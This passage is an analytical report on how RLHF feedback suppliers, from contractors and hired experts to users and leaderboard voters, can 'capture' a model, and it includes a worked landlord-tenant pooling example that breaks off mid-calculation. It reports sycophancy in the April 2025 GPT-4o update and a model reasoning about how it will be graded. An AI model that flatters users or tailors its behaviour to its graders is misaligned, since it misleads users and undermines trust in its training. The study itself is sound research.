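Coyne uses the term "extension" for the way OpenAI used its InstructGPT contractors. Under this approach, annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to them when the two disagree. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

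Annotators can instead provide evidence, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. When the evidence is about facts, such as whether a dose is toxic, the best annotators are the ones who know most. Evidence may also be about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds a word offensive, and then a representative group is normally the best source, as in an opinion poll.

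Annotators with authority settle a question because of who they are, whether or not they know more than anyone else. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator lacks this authority, but a group might acquire it if the developer chose its members at random or to represent the population, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. Governments set up independent agencies to supervise the government itself, and Coyne sees no reason in principle why a developer could not likewise give the annotators it pays authority over the company.

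Coyne does not discuss capture, but each role implies a different way for it to happen:

| Role | What annotators contribute | What capture would be |
|---|---|---|
| **Extension** | The designers' judgment, applied to more cases | The annotators' preferences displace the designers' |
| **Evidence about facts** | Knowledge | Their errors consistently lean in their own favour |
| **Evidence about preferences** | A picture of what the community thinks | Their own preferences pass for the community's |
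| **Authority** | Decisions on the community's behalf | A narrow group holds the seats and decides for itself |

For a case in any row to count as capture, the affected public also has to lose. This condition matters most for extension, where the annotators directly harm the company. If a company wanted its model to push expensive products and the annotators quietly marked such answers down, they would have defeated the company's purpose but helped the public, so it would not be capture.

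Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each question. A company may decide for itself whether its model sounds excited or neutral, partly because the model is its property. Whether the model should take a stance on a disputed election calls for democratic authority. Evidence should settle whether a medicine's dose is accurate. Suppliers could therefore capture a model on one subject but not on another.

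In practice developers mix the roles or leave them vague. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to use the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne also warns of developers who present annotators as independent experts or representatives while making the real decisions themselves. The annotators then appear responsible for a harmful answer, though most of the responsibility still belongs to the company. To find the annotators' mandate, an investigator has to look at how the company chose and instructed them as well as what it announced.

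### Are the values really the company's?

One objection to extending the idea of capture to feedback suppliers is that annotators may only apply the company's rules. If so, the model's values are the company's, and the annotators have not captured the model.

The objection isn't decisive if the rules leave some cases unsettled, and Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that they do. The paper cites findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the stated principles either conflict or favour neither answer. The annotator still has to choose in those cases, and the choice reflects their own sense of what matters. The InstructGPT contractors often disagreed with one another even with OpenAI's detailed guidance.

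But this discretion can lead to capture only if annotators share preferences where the rules give no answer. If one annotator likes bold advice and the next likes cautious advice, their tastes may roughly cancel out. Annotators can share preferences because of how the company selects them. OpenAI screened its contractors partly for agreement with its researchers, so a model that reflects the contractors' preferences could be reflecting those of the researchers who picked them.

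The objection therefore holds for questions that the rules decide, and any complaint about those should be directed at the company. For the remaining questions, one could test whether the annotators have their own influence by keeping the rules fixed and retraining the model with a different group of annotators. If the model's behaviour moves towards the new group's preferences, they do.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

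A model can also favour whoever is using it, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The best-known case began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

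The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, though none specifically tracked flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

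This looks like capture in some ways, since users supplied feedback and the model became more pleasing to them. But the change lasted only a few days, and it endangered the same users it pleased. It also had no fixed beneficiary, because the model would have agreed even with a user who had never given feedback.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how human judgments can produce sycophancy. If annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and further training makes the model agree more. They write that this bias is "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate". The same reward model can favour agreement with people on both sides.

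To measure the bias toward agreeing with users, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, flattery increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

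Flattery can be told apart from capture by having the same person question copies of a model that were tuned by different groups. For example, landlords might tune one copy and tenants another, and a tenant might then ask both whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of a worn carpet. If both copies side with the tenant, and both side with the landlord when a landlord asks, they are flattering the user. If each copy sides with the group that tuned it, whoever is asking, the suppliers have captured the model. The comparison would not show which copy, if either, is right about the law.

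The test has to measure the direction of the change as well as its size, because some suppliers may encourage flattery more than others. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who grade answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent annotators do, because they share any misconception in the question. Replacing users with hired annotators might therefore make a model less flattering without moving it towards either side of any dispute.

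Flattery can still harm other people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on advice about personal relationships, which found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unethical. If landlords use a model much more than tenants do, flattery alone will produce more answers that favour landlords. Tenants would have reason to complain, but changing the annotators might not help them.

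### Other problems that resemble capture

An unrepresentative group of suppliers may do no harm. If every annotator lived in one city but shared the rest of the country's views on the relevant questions, the model would be much the same as one trained on feedback from the whole country. Even when the suppliers' tastes differ from other people's, the difference may not harm those people much. A skewed sample is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm.

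Control by the owner is a separate problem, because the bias comes from the company's decisions, as with the shopping agent told to favour certain sellers. Collecting more feedback may not help if the company has already decided what the model is for. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on OpenAI's programme for public input, argues that participation is then "in name only".

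Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses it separately from the difficulty of finding representative annotators. One malicious annotator acting alone can attempt poisoning, whereas capture can result from thousands of honest judgments. Deliberate misreporting by a group in its own interest falls between the two, and the section "Suppliers who steer on purpose, and users who leave" covers it.

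*Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), defines value capture as what happens when a person or organization with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, which then takes over their decisions. Nguyen describes two travellers who skipped operas and dinners on a European holiday because they had not yet walked enough steps. Value capture can be voluntary, and nobody else has to profit from it. A developer could suffer from it if it began to treat users' approval ratings as the goal rather than as a rough sign of quality. OpenAI came close to this when it trusted the numbers over its testers' doubts. But Nguyen's definition excludes people who keep checking a measure against what they really want, and OpenAI made that check within days.

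AI companies may also capture the government bodies that regulate them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024. Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. In regulatory capture the companies do the capturing, while feedback capture may harm them. Wei and colleagues also argue that regulators need to hear from industry, so influence becomes capture only when it puts private interests unjustly ahead of public ones. The same distinction applies to feedback, since developers collect it because they want it to influence the model.

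### Suppliers who never intended to gain

Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, the definition of feedback capture does not require intent. An annotator choosing between two answers usually can't tell how the choice will affect the finished model, let alone plan to benefit from it. The recruiters who prefer cautious summaries are trying to do a good job. Requiring intent would exclude the most likely form of the problem.

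Because the definition leaves out intent, it is open to Noll's objection that anyone who looks for winners will find them. The main protection against this is the requirement that the suppliers' feedback caused the tilt. If the model would have favoured the same group without their feedback, the suppliers have not captured it, even if they benefit from the tilt.

Intent still matters for the remedy. A developer can dismiss annotators who cheat, but dismissing honest ones would achieve little if their replacements came from the same profession and shared their views. The developer would instead need to add people with different interests or change what it asks annotators to judge.

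Suppliers might also gain something other than money, such as having their manners or moral views treated as normal while others have to explain themselves. But the less tangible the gain, the harder it is to distinguish capture from ordinary bias, and a claim of capture that rests only on intangible gains is weak.

### Doctors, and products for paying customers

Doctors who grade medical answers are not typical of the patients who will read them. This is an advantage when the question is the dose of a medicine, because the doctors' role is to provide evidence about facts. The model should follow the doctors on such questions even when popular opinion disagrees.

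How strongly a model should urge people to see a doctor depends partly on facts, such as how often a given symptom turns out to be serious. It also depends on how much lost pay or worry is worth accepting to avoid a small risk. That is a value judgment, and doctors' medical training does not make them experts on it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that RLHF is compatible with letting either experts on values or the affected public decide what the feedback should be.

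Even so, a model's caution would not prove capture. Doctors paid per visit might gain from extra appointments, while salaried doctors with full waiting rooms would probably prefer fewer. Many patients would also accept the caution if someone explained what it prevents. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the model recommends more visits than informed patients would want, that the doctors' feedback caused this, and that doctors benefit.

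If a coding assistant is meant only for the programmers who pay for it, and their feedback shapes it, it ought to suit them. Capture requires that a model also affect people who don't supply feedback, and a narrow tool may affect few of them. LaCroix makes the related point that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was easier to align partly because it had a narrow target and few people had a direct stake in it.

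Suppose a company sells landlords a model for screening tenants and tunes it on landlords' ratings. The model affects tenants, who didn't buy it, and may treat them badly. But if the company openly sells it as the landlord's tool, this isn't feedback capture, because the model is like the landlord's lawyer, whom nobody expects to be neutral. Any unfair treatment is a matter for housing and discrimination law. It would be feedback capture if the company presented the model as an impartial assessor, or if a housing authority adopted it to serve both sides, since its mandate would then include tenants. Defining capture by the mandate does let a company avoid the label by promising little, so a model that isn't captured may still be unfair.

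### Whether models should follow their users' values

One response is that a model should follow the values of the person using it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote, "We build these models for our users", and said that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. It promised them more control over how the model behaves. People generally know their own tastes better than an annotator does, and letting each user choose would leave feedback suppliers with less to decide.

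This works well for the length and tone of an answer. It does much less for people outside the conversation whom the answer affects, such as the tenant whose application a landlord is discussing. Adapting the model to the landlord's values could leave that tenant worse off. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents should fit users' well-being and society's norms as well as the intentions of users and developers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a scheme by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that treats the AI system, the user, the developer and society as four separate parties. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk on the same line of work criticizes existing approaches for neglecting the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect.

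That need for justification does not give everyone a veto. A landlord may turn down an applicant who can't afford the rent, and a reasonable applicant can accept that. But the applicant deserves a reason that doesn't depend on the landlord being the customer. User control also leaves the original feedback suppliers with some influence, because every model needs default behaviour and many users will never change it.

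## Who supplies the feedback

According to the first premise, feedback suppliers are a narrow part of the affected public. The ideal test would compare each group's supply share, the fraction of the feedback that comes from it, with its population share, the fraction of the affected public that belongs to it. If lawyers supplied 5% of a model's feedback and made up 0.5% of the people it affects, their supply share would be ten times their population share. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give supply shares in the training data summaries they published in 2026, so the evidence consists mostly of headcounts, pay rates and hiring methods.

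### Annotators

OpenAI's early annotators are still among the best documented. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the company surveyed the people who compared summaries. They came from a range of countries and age groups but were "more likely to be White and American". The researchers also wrote that, on tasks where people might disagree, the annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect.

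Two years later, 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Of those who gave their nationality, 22% were Filipino (about four people), 22% Bangladeshi (also about four) and 17% American (about three). Seven other countries had one person each. The Philippines and Bangladesh have under 4% of the world's population, while India and China, with more than a third, had one respondent between them. About three-quarters of the group were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

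These figures only partly fit a common criticism. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, write that human feedback has often come from "WEIRD" groups (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), including crowdworkers, tech workers and students. InstructGPT's contractors were educated, but most of those who answered were not Western. So few answered that we can't safely conclude much more than that they were young graduates from a handful of countries.

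OpenAI's researchers say they could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so they could not use hiring quotas to correct the balance. Instead, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and used the answers in their selection. They also graded the quality of candidates' replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cut-off of 6 out of 7. OpenAI also screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, so the contractors may have varied less in opinion than in nationality.

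The contractors also had some discretion. In the instructions for grading the finished model, OpenAI told them to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. When two answers were harmful in different ways, they were to consider which was more likely to harm "an end user", whom OpenAI described as the person most affected by the task. But the person using the model and the person most affected can be different people. If a bank uses a model to summarize loan applications, the loan officer is the user and the applicant has the most at stake. OpenAI mentioned loan applications as a high-stakes subject in the instructions but didn't say whether the loan officer or the applicant should come first.

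Annotators can interpret even the instruction to reward truthful answers in different ways. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries wanted from AI systems, in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant the opinions of experts, and others wanted the model to state unpopular views. Annotators who shared one of these meanings could pass it on to a model while following their instructions exactly.

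Developers have since become less informative. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in 2026, Anthropic says it finds workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It commits to using platforms that pay fairly and look after their workers, but does not give the number of workers, their countries or their ages. On the same subject, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states only that the company and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks. Outsiders can therefore learn more about annotators from the 2022 survey of 19 people than from either document.

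### Lawyers, bankers and other hired experts

Developers have been hiring people for their professional knowledge. By early 2026, Mercor, a company founded in 2023, was paying around 30,000 people by the hour to train AI models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* That is about 750 times as many as worked on InstructGPT. They included lawyers, doctors, financial consultants and cooks, and their work was often for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

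Mercor's competitors have grown quickly too. Handshake started as a job site for graduates and began selling AI training work in 2025. Its annualized revenue from that work was $5 million to $10 million within a few months, $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion later that year, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Much of this presumably goes to the contractors, since it is gross revenue.

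Two OpenAI projects give an idea of who does the work:

- **Project Mercury** employed more than 100 former investment bankers at about $150 an hour. Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps 100+ Ex-Bankers for 'Project Mercury' to Train AI*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, says they wrote prompts, built financial models of mergers and stock market listings, and refined the AI's attempts. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot and took tests in accounting and modelling.
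- **Project Stagecraft** is much larger. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), OpenAI and Handshake pay 3,000 to 4,000 specialists at least $50 an hour to simulate work in hundreds of occupations, from soil science to commercial flying. Each contractor invents a worker, sets that worker's goals and writes the prompts such a person might use.

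Data work used to be associated with low pay. In 2023 *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for an OpenAI safety filter took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

The new recruits are a narrow group. Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* notes that Stagecraft concentrates on knowledge work rather than manual labour. Its occupations include animal husbandry, but a project focused on knowledge work has more use for a farm manager's reports than for a farmhand's knowledge. The experts also need spare time. Futurism describes Mercor's contractors as often unemployed and struggling, and some are teaching a model to do the job they lost. They may therefore have different interests from successful colleagues with the same training. For example, a laid-off banker has less to gain than a managing director from a model that makes banks look good.

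Experts who write rubrics decide what counts as a good answer, so they have more discretion than annotators who pick between two answers. Developers limit this discretion. Two reviewers at Handshake and a third at OpenAI check each Stagecraft submission. But reviewers looking for professional quality may not notice an assumption that the whole profession shares.

These experts often don't know who they are working for. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* summarizes the experience of Katya, whom Mercor recruited while she was out of work. She joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made those answers good. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. Mercor's contractors also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which make it hard for outsiders to check who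 they are. The 260 physicians who advise OpenAI are an exception in that the company publishes how many there are and how many countries they work in.

### Project Lily

Some contractors grade answers to questions from real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of people for this work. Each contractor reads a ChatGPT user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to want, and rates and criticizes several possible replies.

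Contractors influence the result at each of these steps. They choose tasks from a dashboard, so people who like legal questions can presumably take more of them. For the summary, they have to guess what a stranger meant. When they rate the replies, OpenAI asks them to look for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and people from different countries or generations may disagree on how much warmth is appropriate.

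OpenAI also uses the project to correct faults that users may not mind. Internal documents showed contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. This moves some power from users to contractors, because a contractor can give a poor mark to an answer that pleased the user.

The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it uses a model to filter out personal details but admits the model can miss some. A summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user sometimes appears above the prompt and can include where the user may live. This could help a contractor judge an answer by the user's circumstances, but the contractor still has to guess what someone in those circumstances would want. Users can't correct a wrong guess, and one person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor was reading their conversations.

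*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has people review conversations, but only for users who have switched on the relevant setting. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

### Users

Users are by far the largest group of potential suppliers, since ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million. OpenAI's most detailed study of them is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers personal accounts up to mid-2025. At that point, about 10% of the world's adults used the service. The share of users with typically feminine names had risen from around a fifth just after launch to slightly more than half, and use was growing especially fast in poorer countries. But among adults who gave their age, those under 26 still sent nearly half of the messages.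 More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, although graduates and people in well-paid professions used ChatGPT for work more than others did.

Claude's users in 2025 were richer, more technical and less like the world's population than ChatGPT's, who were a fairly broad group that skewed young. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, accounted for 21.6% of Claude use, while India, with about 18%, accounted for 7.2%. Countries with 1% higher income per person had roughly 0.7% more use per person. More than a third of conversations were about computing and mathematics, mostly programming.

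Only some users' conversations train a model, and the default settings strongly affect whose. OpenAI says it may train on people's activity in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic says in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it may use chats and coding sessions if users allow it. These policies differ less than their wording suggests. When Anthropic introduced the choice in August 2025, it showed existing users a window with permission already switched on, as TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Under both policies, people who accept the default probably supply much of the data, while those who handle confidential matters or worry about privacy are more likely to opt out.

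Users have the most direct influence when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, as they did before the flattering GPT-4o update, because this gives the developer a judgment, while a saved conversation mainly gives it questions. Anthropic treats a press of the button as permission to use the conversation, so people who have otherwise declined to share their chats can still supply feedback this way. Users can rate however they like, since nobody gives them instructions or checks their ratings. Delighted and annoyed users probably press the buttons more than satisfied ones, but neither company's training summary covers how many people press them or who they are.

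Anthropic says its training data may also include material from its employees' use of internal models. Its staff are a tiny fraction of the affected public, and they are likely to try a new model before anyone else. The company does not say how much of this material it uses, or whether it includes the employees' opinions of the answers.

### Business clients

By default, businesses supply much less data than individuals. OpenAI does not train on what companies send through its API (which connects their software to its models) unless they opt in, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an online profile of the model. Companies have good reasons to want this default, such as protecting trade secrets and customers' details.

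Customers of OpenAI's API wrote 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model and all of those used in the reinforcement learning that followed. Ouyang and colleagues took at most about 200 prompts from any one organization, which stopped the heaviest customers from dominating. At least 96% of the data was in English. Customers largely determined the topics of the answers that contractors judged, and this matters because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data.

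Clients can still influence training without handing over any data, because developers want to sell to them. In October 2025 Reuters reported that business customers brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes a statement in which OpenAI advertised "targeted training for professional environments" when it launched the model in September 2026. In Project Mercury, OpenAI could pay former bankers to produce spreadsheets similar to those of banks and explain what a bank would expect, so banks did not have to send their own.

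Evaluations have a similar effect. The system card for Claude Opus 5 has a chapter on "real-world professional tasks" with seven tests, including one for legal work and one for office documents. A test does not itself train a model, but a developer that publishes its scores has a reason to raise them and will look for training data that does so. Whoever decides what counts as good work on a test therefore has some influence over the model, even if they never see the model.

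Calling all of this capture would be an exaggeration. If a company trains its model to build merger models because banks pay for them, it is making a commercial decision about the model's abilities, which takes nothing from people who never need a merger model. It is more concerning if the same bankers' judgments affect the model's advice to a saver about whether to trust a bank. Neither the revenue figures nor the lists of tests can show whether that happens.

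### Leaderboard voters

Members of the public also rate models on websites that rank them. The best known began as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which OpenAI also used to learn from its contractors.

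Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, but few people have a reason to spend time comparing chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. The researchers who run the site expected these users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Voters write their own questions and follow no guidelines, so they have as much discretion as the people who press ChatGPT's feedback buttons.

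These votes can do more than inform shoppers only if developers take them into account, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gave strong reasons to think that they do. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains from luck as well as quality. If 27 versions are equally good and their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

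When a company uses votes to choose which version of a model to release, the voters gain some control over which model the public gets. The company keeps whatever pleased them, whether accuracy or a livelier style. In April 2025 Meta reached second place in user voting with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public.

Developers can also train directly on the votes and questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received around 20% of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely available weights had received about 30% between them. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% when the mixture had none. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that their policy on testing unreleased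 models had been public. The experiment shows that developers could benefit from learning the voters' tastes, but it is less clear how far they did so with the models they sold.

### The authors of written principles

All these groups lose some influence when a developer relies on written principles and lets AI models do the grading. Anthropic says it aimed the post-training of Claude Opus 5 at the values in Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should think and behave. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

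Very few people write these documents. Anthropic named Amanda Askell, a staff philosopher, as the primary author of the version of its constitution published in January 2026, and credited Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. It also thanked several Claude models for comments on drafts and said it had consulted outside experts. OpenAI's staff write its Model Spec. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe that the public generally does not help write such principles, though companies have experimented with public panels.

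The authors are easily the smallest group of suppliers as a share of the affected public. They also have the most discretion, since they write the rules that others apply, although the annotators still decide cases the rules leave open. The authors' decisions are at least public, unlike those of the contractors on Project Lily.

Both documents also give business clients a formal rank. The Model Spec places instructions from the businesses and programmers who build on OpenAI's models above users' instructions, within limits that OpenAI sets. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to treat these clients somewhat like an employer it trusts, but not unconditionally, and forbids clients to turn the model against users' basic interests. It also asks Claude to consider the interests of other people, who cannot give it instructions. Clients therefore have an advantage that does not depend on supplying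 feedback.

AI graders do not entirely remove the influence of the people who supplied earlier feedback. A grader has usually learned from human judgments, so its preferences may partly be those of people who worked on an older model. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, so the feedback behind those models can also influence the new one, and a bias could persist after the person who introduced it has left. Models can also tailor their behaviour to their graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, and behaviour learned that way may reflect the grader's weaknesses rather than anyone's values.

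### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template, and enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 of these summaries and identified 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab gave the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The best grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

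Better grades would not mean much more information about who supplies the feedback. The template has fields for public datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for the people who judge answers. OpenAI mentioned its vendors and professionals under "other sources". Under the same heading, Anthropic listed only printed texts it had acquired, though elsewhere in the form it said that its training data included preference data for reinforcement learning. A developer could complete every field carefully without saying how many annotators it had.

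| Supplier | Selection filter | Discretion | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators** | Data work platforms; screening tests, including agreement with researchers at OpenAI in 2022 | Moderate: they follow instructions but decide unclear cases | 19 survey answers from InstructGPT. **Undisclosed** in the 2026 documents: numbers, countries and ages |
| **Hired experts** | Credentials, automated interviews, spare time | High when they write rubrics, subject to review | Press reports of numbers and pay; OpenAI's count of its physicians. **Undisclosed** in the training summaries: numbers and professions |
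| **Project Lily contractors** | Hiring by OpenAI; they choose their own tasks | Moderate: they interpret the user's request and rate replies | Hundreds of people, from leaked documents. **Undisclosed** in OpenAI's training summary: the project and its staff |
| **Users** | Choice of chatbot, privacy settings, willingness to press a button | Complete when they press a button; otherwise they mostly supply questions | Usage studies from 2025. **Undisclosed** in the training summaries: who shares chats or presses buttons |
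| **AI company employees** | Working at the company | Unclear | Anthropic may train on their use of internal models. **Undisclosed:** how much |
| **Business clients** | Ability to pay; opting in to share data | Indirect, through the tasks and tests developers choose | Default data terms and some evaluations. **Undisclosed** in the training summaries: which tasks clients' needs inspired |
| **Leaderboard voters** | Interest in comparing chatbots | Complete: they choose both question and winner | Vote counts and research on private testing |
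| **Authors of principles** | Employment by the developer, or an invitation to advise it | Very high | The published documents; Anthropic names its main authors |

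## How a share of the feedback becomes a share of the influence

Outsiders do not know what share of the feedback each group supplied for any major model, but they can work out what effect a given share would have. Pooling counts every comparison equally, so a group that makes up a fifth of the public but supplies four-fifths of the comparisons has four-fifths of the weight in setting the scores. According to the third premise of the capture argument, training passes the group's preferences on to the finished model. Whether this changes the model's answers depends on how strongly each side feels and how hard the developer trains the model to raise its score.

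### Landlords and tenants

This example is illustrative and uses invented numbers. In a certain town, 20% of people are landlords and 80% are tenants. A developer tunes a model on the townspeople's comparisons, but landlords supply 80% of them. One prompt asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of a worn carpet. Answer A takes the landlord's side, answer B takes the tenant's, and the law leaves room for both. On the reward model's scale, every landlord prefers A by one point and every tenant prefers B by two. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that a landlord picks A 73.1% of the time and a tenant picks it 11.9% of the time. In the pooled data,

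share of comparisons won by A = (0.8 × 73.1%) + (0.2 × 11.9%) = 60.9%

The reward model can give each answer only one score, so the best it can do is match this overall share, which it does by scoring A 0.44 points above B. The landlords' answer gets the higher score, although four in five people prefer the other one and feel more strongly about it.

If each group's supply share equalled its population share, A would win only 24.2% of comparisons and B would lead by 1.14 points. The result flips when the landlords' supply share passes 62.2%:

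| Landlords' supply share | Comparisons won by A | A's lead in score | How often the tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 24.2% | −1.14 | under 0.01% |
| **50%** | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |
| **60%** | 48.6% | −0.05 | 37% |
| **65%** | 51.7% | 0.07 | 66% |
| **80%** | 60.9% | 0.44 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the model was equally likely to give either answer before reinforcement learning, and that the developer set the penalty coefficient β to 0.1.

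When landlords supply half of the comparisons, two and a half times their share of the population, their answer still loses. A skewed supply is therefore not enough by itself to change which answer wins. Near the tipping point, though, raising the landlords' share of the comparisons from 60% to 65% increases how often the model gives their answer from about a third of the time to two-thirds.

### Pooling as a lottery among suppliers

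The same arithmetic applies well beyond one question about a carpet. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on average, a pooled model benefits or harms everyone exactly as much as a lottery would. The lottery answers each question by drawing one of the people who judged it, with chances equal to their supply shares, and doing what that person chooses. In the town, it would draw a landlord four times out of five.

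The proof assumes that people use the model for the same mix of questions as in training, and that a weighted sum of an answer's features can describe what each person wants. It applies only to a model that gives each answer with the probability the pooled comparisons imply, 61% and 39% in the example. Stronger optimisation makes the result more lopsided.

An experiment shows the effect of supply share on an actual reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of annotators with different tastes, pooled their comparisons in various ratios and measured how well the reward model predicted each group's choices:

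| Majority to minority in the data | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| **1 to 1** | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| **2 to 1** | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| **6 to 1** | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| **10 to 1** | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the minority's share of the data had fallen to a third, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than random guessing, which would be right half of the time. Most of the loss in accuracy had already happened by then, and the majority gained little from outnumbering the minority further.

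Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on the pooled scores and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the untuned model, from each group's point of view. With ten majority users to each minority user, the tuned model won only 45% to 46% of the comparisons for the minority in three separate tests, so the minority would have been better off without the training. The tests used just 50 prompts and the results vary a little, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentages. The annotators were also simulated, with tastes more sharply separated than those of real groups.

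These results support the third premise for questions on which groups disagree. Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on flattery. Because a reward model learns from people's choices, they call any systematic tilt in its scores "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

### How optimisation enlarges a small lead

In the town, landlords' choices and tenants' choices add up to a 61 to 39 split, but the tuned model gives A 99% of the time. The difference comes from reinforcement learning. In the ideal solution, a lead in score multiplies the starting odds by exp(lead / β), and

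exp(0.44 / 0.1) ≈ 83

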